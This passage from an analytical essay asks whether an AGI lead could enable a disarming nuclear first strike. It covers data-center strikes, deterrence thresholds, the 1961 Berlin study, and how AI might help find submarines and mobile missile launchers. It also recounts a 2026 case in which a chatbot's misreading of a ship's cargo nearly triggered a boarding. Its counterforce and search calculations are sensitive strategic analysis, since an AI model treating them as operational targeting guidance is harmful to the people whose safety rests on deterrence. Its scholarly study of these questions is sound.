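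The strikes are much weaker evidence about nuclear deterrence, and Iran's choice of targets shows little about whether a government would bomb data centers inside the United States or China. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so Iran did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from either. An American company owned the buildings, but the United States was already at war with Iran and had far less drastic ways to respond than a nuclear strike.

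The damage gives some idea of what a small attack can do. The drones knocked out two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirates region and interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. Yet the disruption stayed mostly local, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). Amazon designs its services so that other sites can take over when one fails, and it told customers to move their work to other regions. It has 39 regions worldwide.

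### Whether a limited strike could stop an AI program

Training a large AI model is harder to move to another data center than a banking app, because it needs many thousands of specialized chips with very fast connections between them. A developer that lost its largest site might have to pause training for months. But Google had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers by 2023, and a developer can easily keep copies of a finished model elsewhere. Bombing would also leave most of the researchers and their knowledge in place.

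A limited strike could seriously delay a program that concentrates its computing at one site but would do little to one that spreads it across many. Suppose a program divides its computing equally among 20 sites and needs 12 months to finish a project. If an attacker destroys three sites and the work can move to the others, the project takes about 14 months. If one site instead holds 60 percent of the computing, destroying it stretches the project to 30 months, unless the owner rebuilds sooner.

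In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Governments could make this even harder by hiding and hardening their sites. An attacker would also need to know which sites mattered most, and might have to strike again whenever the rival rebuilt.

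A campaign on that scale would be far more dangerous than a single raid. If retaliation were certain, the chance of it leading to a wider war were 80 percent, and the chance of that war going nuclear were 15 percent, the risk of nuclear war would be 12 percent. That is well above the 5 percent limit in the starting case of the break-even test. The small raid described at the start carries a risk of only 0.9 percent. But if it removed just a tenth of the danger from the rival's AGI, its limit would fall to 1 percent, and even slight losses from the conventional fighting would make the raid not worth the risk.

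Nuclear deterrence therefore gives data centers only partial protection. An immediate nuclear response to a small raid is unlikely, given China's declared policy and the record of past attacks, so an attacker would have more to fear from the war that might follow. That fear would discourage a long campaign much more than a single night of bombing. This may be enough to protect a dispersed program, which a single night of bombing would not stop. A program that depends on a few large sites is more exposed, and a rival that expects it to spread out has a reason to strike before it does.

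## How much surviving retaliation deters a disarming first strike?

A disarming first strike, unlike a raid on data centers, would almost certainly bring nuclear retaliation with whatever weapons were left. Deterrence depends on how many weapons the attacker thinks will survive and how many it would accept being hit by. Estimates of the number needed to deter range from one warhead to several hundred.

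### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known numerical answer. He wanted American forces to be capable of "assured destruction", meaning they could absorb a full Soviet attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. In *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* (1964), a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson that the National Security Archive has published, McNamara admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction this required. But he suggested 55 million deaths, about a quarter of the Soviet population, and the loss of more than two-thirds of Soviet industry.

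The standard later fell to 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the policy draws on a book by former Pentagon analysts Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who described these levels as McNamara's judgment, which the president and Congress accepted. Their office also estimated the damage American retaliation would do.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
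|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The second hundred warheads would add much less damage than the first, presumably because the first hundred would already have hit the largest cities. Beyond 200, the extra damage was small compared with the cost. The standard therefore reflects when more warheads stopped being worth buying as much as what would frighten Soviet leaders.

McNamara deliberately set a high bar for how much retaliation must survive, arguing in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case" about the enemy. If both sides in a rivalry reason this way, the attacker will assume that many of the defender's weapons would survive a first strike, while the defender will assume that few would. China's nuclear force could then be large enough to deter the United States but still look inadequate to Chinese leaders.

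### One city

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought far less destruction would deter. In *To Cap the Volcano* (1969), he wrote that real political leaders would see a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as "a catastrophic blunder", and that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond anything in history. He thought analysts who set "acceptable" losses in the tens of millions were describing choices no sane leader would make.

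McNamara seems to have agreed in private. According to Shapley's biography *Promise and Power* (1993), he decided during the Cuban missile crisis that even one Soviet warhead from Cuba on one American city was unacceptable. On October 21, 1962, Kennedy's military advisers told him that an air strike would destroy at best about 90 percent of the known missiles in Cuba. Kennedy went ahead with a naval blockade instead. The estimate covered only missiles that American aircraft had found. Decades later, U.S. officials learned that Soviet forces had also brought about 100 tactical nuclear warheads to the island.

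Minimum deterrence is the policy of keeping only enough weapons to destroy a few of an enemy's cities. Britain, for example, long planned its nuclear force around the ability to destroy Moscow. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) criticized an early version of the idea, in which the journalist Richard Rovere supposed that ten hydrogen bombs would deter the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter pointed out that Rovere had assumed all ten would reach their targets. An attacker might destroy the bombers on the ground, and modest shelters could limit the damage from any bombs that got through.

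Wohlstetter's objection is compatible with Bundy's claim. One warhead may be enough to deter if it is certain to arrive, but a state may need hundreds to be confident that one will.

### What an attacker might accept

Some writers think an attacker with enough at stake would accept a few losses. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that the conditions for a successful first strike depend heavily on whether the attacker would tolerate losing "a city or two". The essay suggests that authoritarian governments, and governments already at war, may be more willing to accept such losses.

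In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn reported asking many Americans how many deaths at home they would accept to honor the US commitment to defend Western Europe. Their answers usually fell between 10 and 60 million. But the question was hypothetical, so the answers may not show what people would accept in a real crisis. Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow in 1957 that socialism would triumph even if nuclear war killed half of humanity, but in 1969 he left Beijing because he feared a Soviet attack.

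Better evidence for Kahn's side comes from wars in which governments thought their survival was at stake. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and kept fighting. But its leaders did not choose those losses in advance, and surrender to Germany would have been worse, whereas a state considering a first strike over AI can choose to wait.

The break-even test described earlier suggests when a government might accept losses. As an illustration, suppose its leaders think that domination by a rival would be as bad as losing ten cities, and that there is a 20 percent chance of it if they wait. Their expected loss from waiting is equivalent to two cities, so a first strike that would remove the danger but lose them one city on average would look worthwhile. If they put the chance of domination at 2 percent, the expected loss from waiting would be only a fifth of a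 city, and the same strike would look terrible. The example shows that Bundy's standard is a claim about how leaders think, and that a sufficiently frightened leader might not share it.

An attacker would also have to consider other nuclear powers. pimpale notes that NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so China might have to disarm Britain and France as well as the United States. It is unclear whether either country would keep that promise after seeing America disarmed. If the United States were the attacker, it would have to consider Russia, which could exploit the loss of even a few American cities.

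### The Berlin study of 1961

American officials considered a first strike in 1961, when the Soviet Union threatened to give East Germany control of access to West Berlin. That September, Carl Kaysen, who worked for Bundy, compared the existing American war plan with a smaller surprise attack in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). He calculated that the existing plan would send about 3,400 weapons at full strength and kill 54 percent of the Soviet population. Soviet leaders would certainly see such a large attack coming, and Kaysen considered retaliation inevitable.

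The smaller attack would concentrate on the bombers and missiles that could reach the United States. Kaysen estimated that it would require 88 aim points and that the first raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens. He thought there was "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success".

Kaysen also proposed holding a large part of the American force in reserve, so that Soviet leaders would know they would lose their own cities if they fired their surviving weapons at American ones. If this worked, some of the surviving weapons would never be used, so an attacker could tolerate more of them. But it would work only if leaders who had just suffered a nuclear attack trusted the attacker's restraint.

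Kaysen acknowledged that the Soviet Union might have more missile sites than American intelligence had found, that its bombers might have dispersed to other bases, and that its missile submarines might be at sea. He called his allowance for aircraft losses "quite arbitrary" and accepted that some Soviet forces might escape however skillfully the Americans carried out the raid. If Soviet radar detected the bombers early, Moscow might launch most of its long-range force, which Kaysen put at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons.

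A phrase like "fair probability" can cover a wide range of odds. Earlier in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had given the CIA's planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs a "fair chance" of success. Peter Wyden's *Bay of Pigs* (1979) reports that the officer responsible for the phrase had meant about 30 percent. The invasion failed within three days. According to The American Prospect (1994), Kennedy had lost confidence in both the CIA and the Joint Chiefs by the time the Berlin crisis began.

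According to Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), Kennedy and his senior advisers only briefly considered responding with a limited first strike if the crisis turned violent. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) recounts that when Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, heard about the plan, he called Kaysen crazy. Officials kept studying the subject, and in late October a draft memorandum to the president, *Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak* (1961), examined what the United States would gain by striking first. The crisis eased without Kennedy ordering an attack.

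This case supports Bundy. The United States had an enormous nuclear advantage and did not strike, even though its officials expected the advantage to shrink as the Soviet Union built more missiles. However, Kennedy never had to choose between a first strike and defeat, because Soviet forces did not seize West Berlin. He also had no reason to expect that the Soviet Union would soon be able to disarm the United States. A leader who expected a rival with AGI to gain that ability would be under more pressure to strike than Kennedy was.

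### China's reliance on an attacker's doubts

For decades, China relied on what strategists call first-strike uncertainty, meaning that its enemies could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon. China did not need to be sure that it could retaliate. In the 1990s, it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and it kept the details of its force secret. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), trace this approach to the belief of Mao and his successors that a small number of weapons would deter.

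In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to simulate a Soviet first strike on China in the 1980s and American first strikes at later dates. He concluded that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. China's deterrent seems to have depended at least as much on its enemies' uncertainty as on the weapons that would have survived.

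To calculate how many weapons of each type survive, a model of this kind starts with the number of weapons and the share that have left their bases, then applies the attacker's chance of finding and destroying each one. For example, China has 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. Suppose an attacker destroys 95 percent of those still at their bases. That percentage and the other figures in the table are illustrative and do not come from Wu's model.

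| Situation | Share of launchers in hiding | Chance of destroying a hidden launcher | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 10% | 20% | 17 |
| Crisis | 80% | 20% | 86 |
| Crisis, with much better tracking | 80% | 95% | 7 |

Five times as many launchers survive if they are sent into hiding, even with the same number of missiles. Much better tracking removes nearly all of that benefit. Even then, seven launchers survive on average, which is plenty by Bundy's standard but almost nothing by McNamara's. Some of the surviving missiles might not reach their targets, because crews could lack warheads or orders, or American interceptors could stop them.

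Uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed can also disappear without any change in China's forces. If American leaders came to believe that an AI had located every Chinese launcher, that uncertainty would no longer protect China, even if the AI were wrong. China's recent nuclear expansion reduces this danger because an attacker would now have to destroy many more weapons.

### The arithmetic of survivors

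To have a good chance of destroying every weapon in a large force, an attacker must be almost certain to destroy each one. If an attacker has the same chance p of destroying each of n weapons, and the attempts are independent, then n × (1 − p) weapons survive on average. The chance that none survives is pⁿ. The following table assumes 100 hidden weapons.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
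|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, one will survive on average, and there is a 26 percent chance that two or more will. Improving from 90 to 99 percent would be a remarkable military achievement, but the attacker would still fail to destroy the whole force nearly two times out of three. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all 100 weapons, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each.

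The same formula shows why about 20 missiles gave China some protection. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each missile would have had only a 36 percent chance of destroying them all. By Bundy's standard, the risk that at least one would survive should have been enough to deter the United States. But if the chance of destroying each missile had been 99.5 percent, the chance of destroying all 20 would have been 90 percent.

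### When one mistake spares many weapons

The independence assumption is unrealistic because a single mistake by the attacker can save many weapons. If China covers its mobile launchers with a new kind of camouflage, an AI trained to recognize them from images may miss dozens. A leak could also warn every crew of the attack.

Linked failures make both complete success and major failure more likely. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker's tracking works as intended, giving each of 100 weapons a 99.9 percent chance of being destroyed. There is a 10 percent chance that the defender has found a way to fool the tracking, which lowers each weapon's chance of being destroyed to 90 percent. On average about one weapon survives, the same as if each weapon independently had a 99 percent chance of being destroyed. But the chance that none survives rises from 37 to 81 percent, and the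 chance that six or more survive rises from about one in 2,000 to about 9 percent.

How linked failures affect deterrence depends on which losses the attacker would accept. A leader who considers the loss of any city unacceptable may find a strike with linked failures more tempting, because complete success is more likely, but a leader who would accept losing one or two cities but not six would find it more frightening. Calculations that treat each weapon's chance of surviving as independent can therefore understate both the chance that a disarming strike succeeds completely and the chance that it ends in disaster.

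Linked failures also make tests less informative. An AI that finds all 50 launchers in a peacetime exercise may have faced the same camouflage and weather each time. Its success shows little about how it would perform after the rival changes its methods.

### Whether a leader would trust an AI

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI knows "with 100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons are. She doubts the president would accept this without question. The president would need some evidence that the AI was right, and the most relevant evidence would come only after the attack had begun.

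An attacker could test parts of the plan. Its navy could check whether an AI can find the navy's own submarines, and its intelligence agencies could compare the AI's claims about Chinese launchers with satellite images or reports from spies. But showing that the AI is accurate enough would take many tests. If it made no mistakes in 300 independent tests, the attacker could be about 95 percent confident that its error rate was below 1 percent. The same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tests without a mistake. Even then, nobody could rehearse the whole attack, as Fearon argues, or be sure how Chinese crews would react to it.

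Governments sometimes rely on untested weapons. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first, because its physicists were confident it would work. A dud would not have exposed American cities to nuclear attack, as a failed disarming strike could. Nuclear retaliation has never been fully tested either, but the defender needs only a few weapons to work, while the attacker's plan must work almost perfectly.

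A more capable AI could gain leaders' trust by being right about many other things. It might predict Chinese troop movements correctly for a year and explain its conclusions better than any human analyst. That record would be reasonable evidence of its general ability, but weak evidence that it had not missed a submarine. A second AI could check the first, but the same decoy might fool both if they had learned from similar data.

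Lalwani's doubts depend on the president knowing about the uncertainty. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, many of the people preparing to act did not know about it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a story for CNN, that the US military had circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

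Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format seems to have made it look trustworthy. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials re-examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

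CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one source who called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That overstates the immediate danger, since China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of war, and a war might not have become nuclear.

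The incident is weak evidence about how accurate a future AGI would be, because the error came from an ordinary chatbot working on one ship's cargo. It is stronger evidence about how military organizations handle AI. Schuler reports that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information produced with AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said that troops must be "very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026).

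AI has also contributed to errors in choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI center, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Officials caught the mistake about the ship because they could recheck the evidence for a single claim. A disarming strike would depend on hundreds of claims about weapons that might move within hours, leaving much less time to check each one. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions, even if it is used only in the sensors and intelligence systems around nuclear command. By the time a list of Chinese launchers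 reached the president, several offices might have summarized it and left out the analysts' doubts.

A president who distrusts AI is less likely to order a disarming strike, but this reassures China only if its leaders expect that distrust to last. After the ship incident, they have some reason to fear that American forces could act on an AI's claim before anyone checks it.

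## Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

An AI can list all of a rival's nuclear weapons only if sensors have detected every one. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, have argued for twenty years that nuclear forces are becoming easier to find and destroy. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, traces their joint work to "The End of MAD?" (2006), which modeled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it could plausibly destroy Russia's whole long-range arsenal. They returned to the subject in 2017. Lieber's *The New Era of Counterforce* summarizes their argument that, although states protect their weapons by hardening or hiding them, accurate missiles undercut hardening and better remote sensing undercuts concealment.

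Missile accuracy matters most against silos, whose locations are already known. Greater accuracy may also make leaders more willing to consider a strike by reducing the deaths it would cause. pimpale cites a 1986 simulation in which fallout from an attack on American silos killed between 2.2 and 14.9 million people, and estimates that such an attack might kill only tens of thousands if it used very precise missiles with much smaller warheads.

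Critics have focused on mobile weapons. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to doubt that American missile submarines would survive. It is less certain that China's forces would. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018), some Chinese strategists agree that the United States might be able to destroy all of them in a first strike.

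### How navies search for submarines

Seawater blocks radar but can carry sound for hundreds of kilometers, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the hunter, but it usually gives only the direction of the noise, not the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, so it can avoid the hunter.

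Submarines have become so quiet that they sometimes fail to hear each other. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer gap near Okinawa that Chinese submarines use to reach the Pacific. The study estimated that an American listening array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine there at 1 to 6 kilometers and might detect a fast one at up to 49 kilometers. The shorter range is the relevant one for missile submarines because they have little reason to move fast.

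A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect this distortion from about a kilometer away. The distortion shrinks with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 216 times as sensitive to detect it from six kilometers. Some researchers claim that new quantum sensors can detect submarines at that range. Stefanick points out that a magnetic decoy could easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

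Satellites can search much larger areas. Radar satellites might detect the 10-to-20-centimeter surface waves made by a shallow, fast submarine. But a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters makes no detectable surface waves, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Lasers can reach some way below the surface, but not through cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 percent of the time.

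Short detection ranges make searching slow. Suppose a hunter moves at speed v and detects anything within a strip of width w. If the submarine moves unpredictably within an area A, the chance of finding it by time t is

P = 1 − e^(−wvt/A)

This chance rises quickly at first and then more slowly, because the submarine may slip into water that the hunter has already searched.

Stefanick works through an example that favors the attacker. Five Chinese missile submarines each patrol a separate area of 600,000 square kilometers, and the United States knows the boundaries. It sends two attack submarines into each area. They travel at 10 kilometers per hour, detect everything within 10 kilometers, and have no false alarms and meet no resistance. If the Chinese submarines stayed still, the Americans would find them all within 63 days. If they moved, the Americans would need about 180 days for a 95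 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of having found all five by then would be only 77 percent if the searches were independent.

If better technology increased the detection range tenfold, the same search would take about 18 days. The hunters would still have to follow the first submarine they found for more than two weeks while they looked for the others.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

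*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) uses declassified documents and interviews to show that the United States once tracked Soviet submarines much better than outside experts thought possible. Early Soviet submarine-launched missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to sail into the Atlantic to threaten American cities. On the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had laid microphones on the seabed. The microphones could pick up submarines from hundreds of miles away because, at a certain depth, water temperature and pressure bend sound back and forth in a channel that carries it very far.

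The microphones gave only a rough position. Aircraft and quiet attack submarines then closed in, and the attack submarines sometimes followed a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol. They followed so closely that they collided with the Soviet submarines at least three times in 1970 alone.

The Soviet Union adapted in the 1970s by building submarines with longer-range missiles. These submarines could hit the United States from "bastions", waters near Soviet ports that the Soviet navy could guard and that were too shallow for long-distance listening. American forces responded by using towed sonar arrays and temporary seabed sensors and by intercepting Soviet communications. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that the navy could count Soviet submarines and "know exactly where they were".

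During the same period, the physicist Richard Garwin called it inconceivable that anyone could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. Long and Green's history is therefore a good reason to distrust confident public statements that submarines are safe, since the best evidence against such statements may be secret. It's weaker evidence that a first strike would have worked, because Jeremiah's confidence was never tested in war and Long and Green take no position on whether an American attack would have succeeded.

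The conditions that helped the United States have also changed. Russian submarines are now much quieter, and Chinese ones are improving. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but only 50 in its whole fleet in 2022. Stefanick considers it very unlikely that the United States will regain its old acoustic advantage. A retired navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that American forces could not be highly certain of finding even China's submarines once a crisis began, because those submarines were not loud enough.

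### What AI could add at sea

AI could help most by combining weak evidence from many sensors. A faint sound might be a submarine, a whale or a distant ship. If a magnetic sensor and a radar satellite also detect something unusual in the same place, a submarine becomes much more likely.

Suppose a navy divides 10 million square kilometers of ocean into 100,000 squares, with five submarines somewhere among them. One kind of sensor detects a submarine 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm in one of every thousand empty squares. A single sweep then produces about 100 false alarms and four or five real detections, and the navy can't tell them apart. If it adds a second, independent kind of sensor that is equally good and counts only the squares where both detect something, false alarms fall to about one in every ten sweeps, and nearly every square it counts contains a submarine.

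But requiring two detections means missing more submarines. Each submarine now has an 81 percent chance of detection, and the chance of detecting all five in the same sweep falls from 59 to 35 percent. More sensors and better algorithms could improve both figures, but the sensors must fail for different reasons, and a storm or a good decoy may affect several at once.

Computing power cannot always make up for poor data. Stefanick explains that tracking software links detections into a path, but false alarms also form plausible paths. Above a certain density of false alarms, the software loses the real submarine even with unlimited computing. A defender can add false targets by using decoys. The Russian design bureau Rubin advertises an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometers. Background noise also helps hide submarines, and in the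 deep central part of the South China Sea it can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

Underwater drones might replace expensive attack submarines as hunters, but their endurance is limited because batteries run down and diesel engines are loud. Drones could follow a submarine in relays, but each would have to call its replacement without being detected. Stefanick generously assumes that they could do this over 10 kilometers, and calculates that covering 10 million square kilometers would still take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. pimpale thinks AI could make drones independent enough for this work and that small nuclear power sources could extend their range. Stefanick argues that quieting the reactor would make a nuclear drone nearly as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

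Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, for two reasons. First, a country can install sensors, mines and drones near its own coast much more easily than its enemy can maintain them there, and the longer an enemy submarine searches, the more likely the defenders are to find it. Second, Stefanick expects sensing technology to improve at about the same pace in the United States, China and Russia.

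That expectation is the weakest part of the forecast if one state gets AGI well before the others. The leader might then develop sensors that its rival could neither match nor understand, and pimpale argues that a large AI lead could create such a gap within a few years. Much of the work is software, such as separating signals from noise, and AI is well suited to it. But a lead in AI would not change how fast magnetic fields weaken with distance or make a slow, deep submarine produce waves. It would help most if existing sensors were already collecting useful evidence that people had missed, and outsiders cannot easily know whether they are.

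### Searching for trucks

Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines. According to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), the United States, China and Russia all use the hunt for mobile launchers as a model for adding AI and data analysis to their targeting. An optical satellite can photograph a launcher in the open, but only by day and under fairly clear skies, conditions that occur over land about 30 percent of the time. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and some can detect moving vehicles.

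The harder part is that a launcher may drive away after a satellite has seen it. If it travels at speed v, and a warhead arrives at time t after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within a distance of vt. An attacker that wants to be sure of destroying it has to cover the whole circle. If one warhead can destroy a launcher anywhere within an area a, the number needed is roughly

N = π(vt)² / a

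The table assumes an illustrative speed of 40 kilometers per hour and an illustrative coverage per warhead of 50 square kilometers or 8 kilometers of road.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Warheads per launcher, open country | Warheads per launcher, a single road |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 26 | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 101 | 10 |

Doubling either the time or the launcher's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed in open country, but only doubles it on a single road with no turnoffs. Real launchers fall between these two cases. Long and Green note that a heavy launcher can use only certain roads, and that rough terrain may keep it from leaving them.

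In the crisis described in the previous section, about 106 of China's 132 launchers for intercontinental missiles would be in hiding. If 30 minutes passed between the last sighting of a launcher in open country and a warhead's arrival, destroying them would take more than 2,700 warheads, while the United States has about 1,770 deployed. If 15 minutes passed, it would take about 740. This time includes the gap between satellite passes, which Pimpale puts at roughly 30 minutes for radar satellites today, the time to make a decision, and the missile's flight. More satellites would shorten the gap, but the flight time would still count unless the satellites could keep watching the launcher and update the missile's target on the way.

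In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, the nuclear engineer Thomas MacDonald simulated the hunt for mobile missiles, from detecting a launcher to planning the attack. He found that tracking launchers reliably would take at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

Satellites have since become cheaper, though the fall in price per satellite overstates the savings. Fetter and Sankaran compare the large radar satellites in a 2007 US government study, at about $1 billion for each additional one, with small commercial ones that cost $5–10 million but survey about a hundredth as much ground. Covering as much ground as one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred small ones, at a total cost of $0.5–1 billion, although they would pass overhead far more often. If AI cut costs to a tenth, as the Foundation for American Innovation expects, MacDonald's system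 would cost a few tens of billions of dollars, which a superpower could afford. According to pimpale, the US military plans to start launching satellites in 2028 to track moving vehicles.

MacDonald's main objection in the thesis is that countermeasures to radar tracking are inexpensive or already available, so the satellites are unlikely to make mobile missiles much less safe. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argued that simple changes in how crews operate could easily protect launchers today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. Li Bin of Tsinghua University, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, also doubted that American radar satellites could follow China's launchers continuously, but warned that the launchers might not survive an attack by the huge American arsenal.

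Disguise may work especially well against AI. In the 1980s Soviet engineers worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary freight truck, of which there were hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. If an AI mistook one truck in a thousand for a launcher, a country with 300,000 trucks would appear to have 300 extra launchers, more than twice as many as China has. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country may never practice with some of its countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker's AI would have no examples of them to learn from.

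The essay by pimpale accepts much of this. It describes covering roads with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras, and estimates that a government could do both within months. But an attacker that built its tracking system secretly might strike before the covers went up. The defender would also lose some of the benefit of mobility, because trucks confined to a few hundred miles of covered road are easier to attack than trucks that can use any highway. So the disagreement with MacDonald is largely about whether the defender would notice the danger in time.

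### Evidence from past hunts

Skeptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. Long and Green think this comparison is misleading. American intelligence had not studied Iraq's launch sites and hiding places beforehand, and Iraqi crews communicated by landline or courier, so there were few radio signals to intercept. A launcher for an intercontinental missile is also much larger than a Scud launcher, and it travels with fuel, command and security vehicles whose crews may need to communicate by radio.

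The United States worked harder on Soviet launchers. After the Soviet Union deployed a road-mobile intercontinental missile in 1985, President Ronald Reagan ordered an urgent program to target such weapons. According to a declassified history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them. Long and Green infer from partial evidence that intercepted signals helped locate some Soviet missiles, but the most important results are still classified. Even if the program had met its goal, a quarter to half of the launchers could have survived. For a force the size of China's today, that would be 33 to 66 missiles.

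Israel had more success against Iran in June 2025. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* concludes that intelligence, covert operations and air strikes significantly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and warns that China's nuclear forces are more vulnerable than their warhead count suggests. The campaign shows that a modern military can destroy many launchers quickly. But Israeli aircraft operated over Iran for days, which American aircraft could not expect to do over inland China. Iran also kept firing missiles until the ceasefire, which Israel could tolerate because they were not nuclear.

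### When the weapons are at home

Most of this searching would be unnecessary if the attack came without warning. pimpale points out that in peacetime most launchers are in their garrisons, most bombers are at their airfields, and many submarines are in port. An attacker already knows where these places are. It would need new technology mainly to find the few submarines at sea and to strike everything else before the other side could respond.

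This is a serious problem for China, which sometimes has only one missile submarine on patrol. It also makes MacDonald's work less reassuring, because hiding techniques cannot protect a launcher that is still in its garage.

But surprise would be difficult to achieve. The essay describes months of preparation across several branches of the military, and calls coordination by far the largest uncertainty. If the plan leaked, the defender could send out its launchers and submarines, and the attacker would again face the much harder search. China has chosen its peacetime basing partly because it has not expected a sudden attack. A government that learned its submarines were vulnerable might also keep more launchers on the road all the time.

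### Finding more and finding all at once

If AI raised the share of Chinese launchers the United States could locate from 30 to 80 percent, 26 of 132 would still be unlocated. An attacker that cannot accept any surviving weapons has to find them all at about the same time.

Information about a target's location soon goes out of date. Even at 5 knots, a submarine could be anywhere in an area of nearly 10,000 square kilometers six hours after a satellite detected it. Finding nine submarines on nine different days therefore helps little unless something keeps tracking each one.

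Darkness and bad weather create a similar problem, even for large bases at known locations. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were in daylight and clear enough to photograph at the same time for only 64 hours in 2021, less than 1 percent of the year.

But as pimpale stresses, an attacker can wait for a good moment. Suppose a tracking system can locate each of nine submarines half of the time, independently of the others. It will locate all nine at once about 0.2 percent of the time, or 17 hours a year. If it can locate each submarine 80 percent of the time, that figure rises to 13 percent. A patient attacker might therefore manage with far less than continuous tracking. But it would have to recognize the moment, be certain that no tenth submarine was at sea, and have its own forces ready to strike before the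 moment passed. Keeping them ready for months would make the plan harder to hide, and a government in a crisis might not have months to wait.

### China's exposure and America's

The United States is much less exposed than China at sea, where it keeps a large part of its nuclear force. It has no mobile launchers on land, so a Chinese attacker would not have to search roads, but it would have to find eight to ten quiet submarines in two oceans. The last row of the table assumes nine American submarines, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being found.

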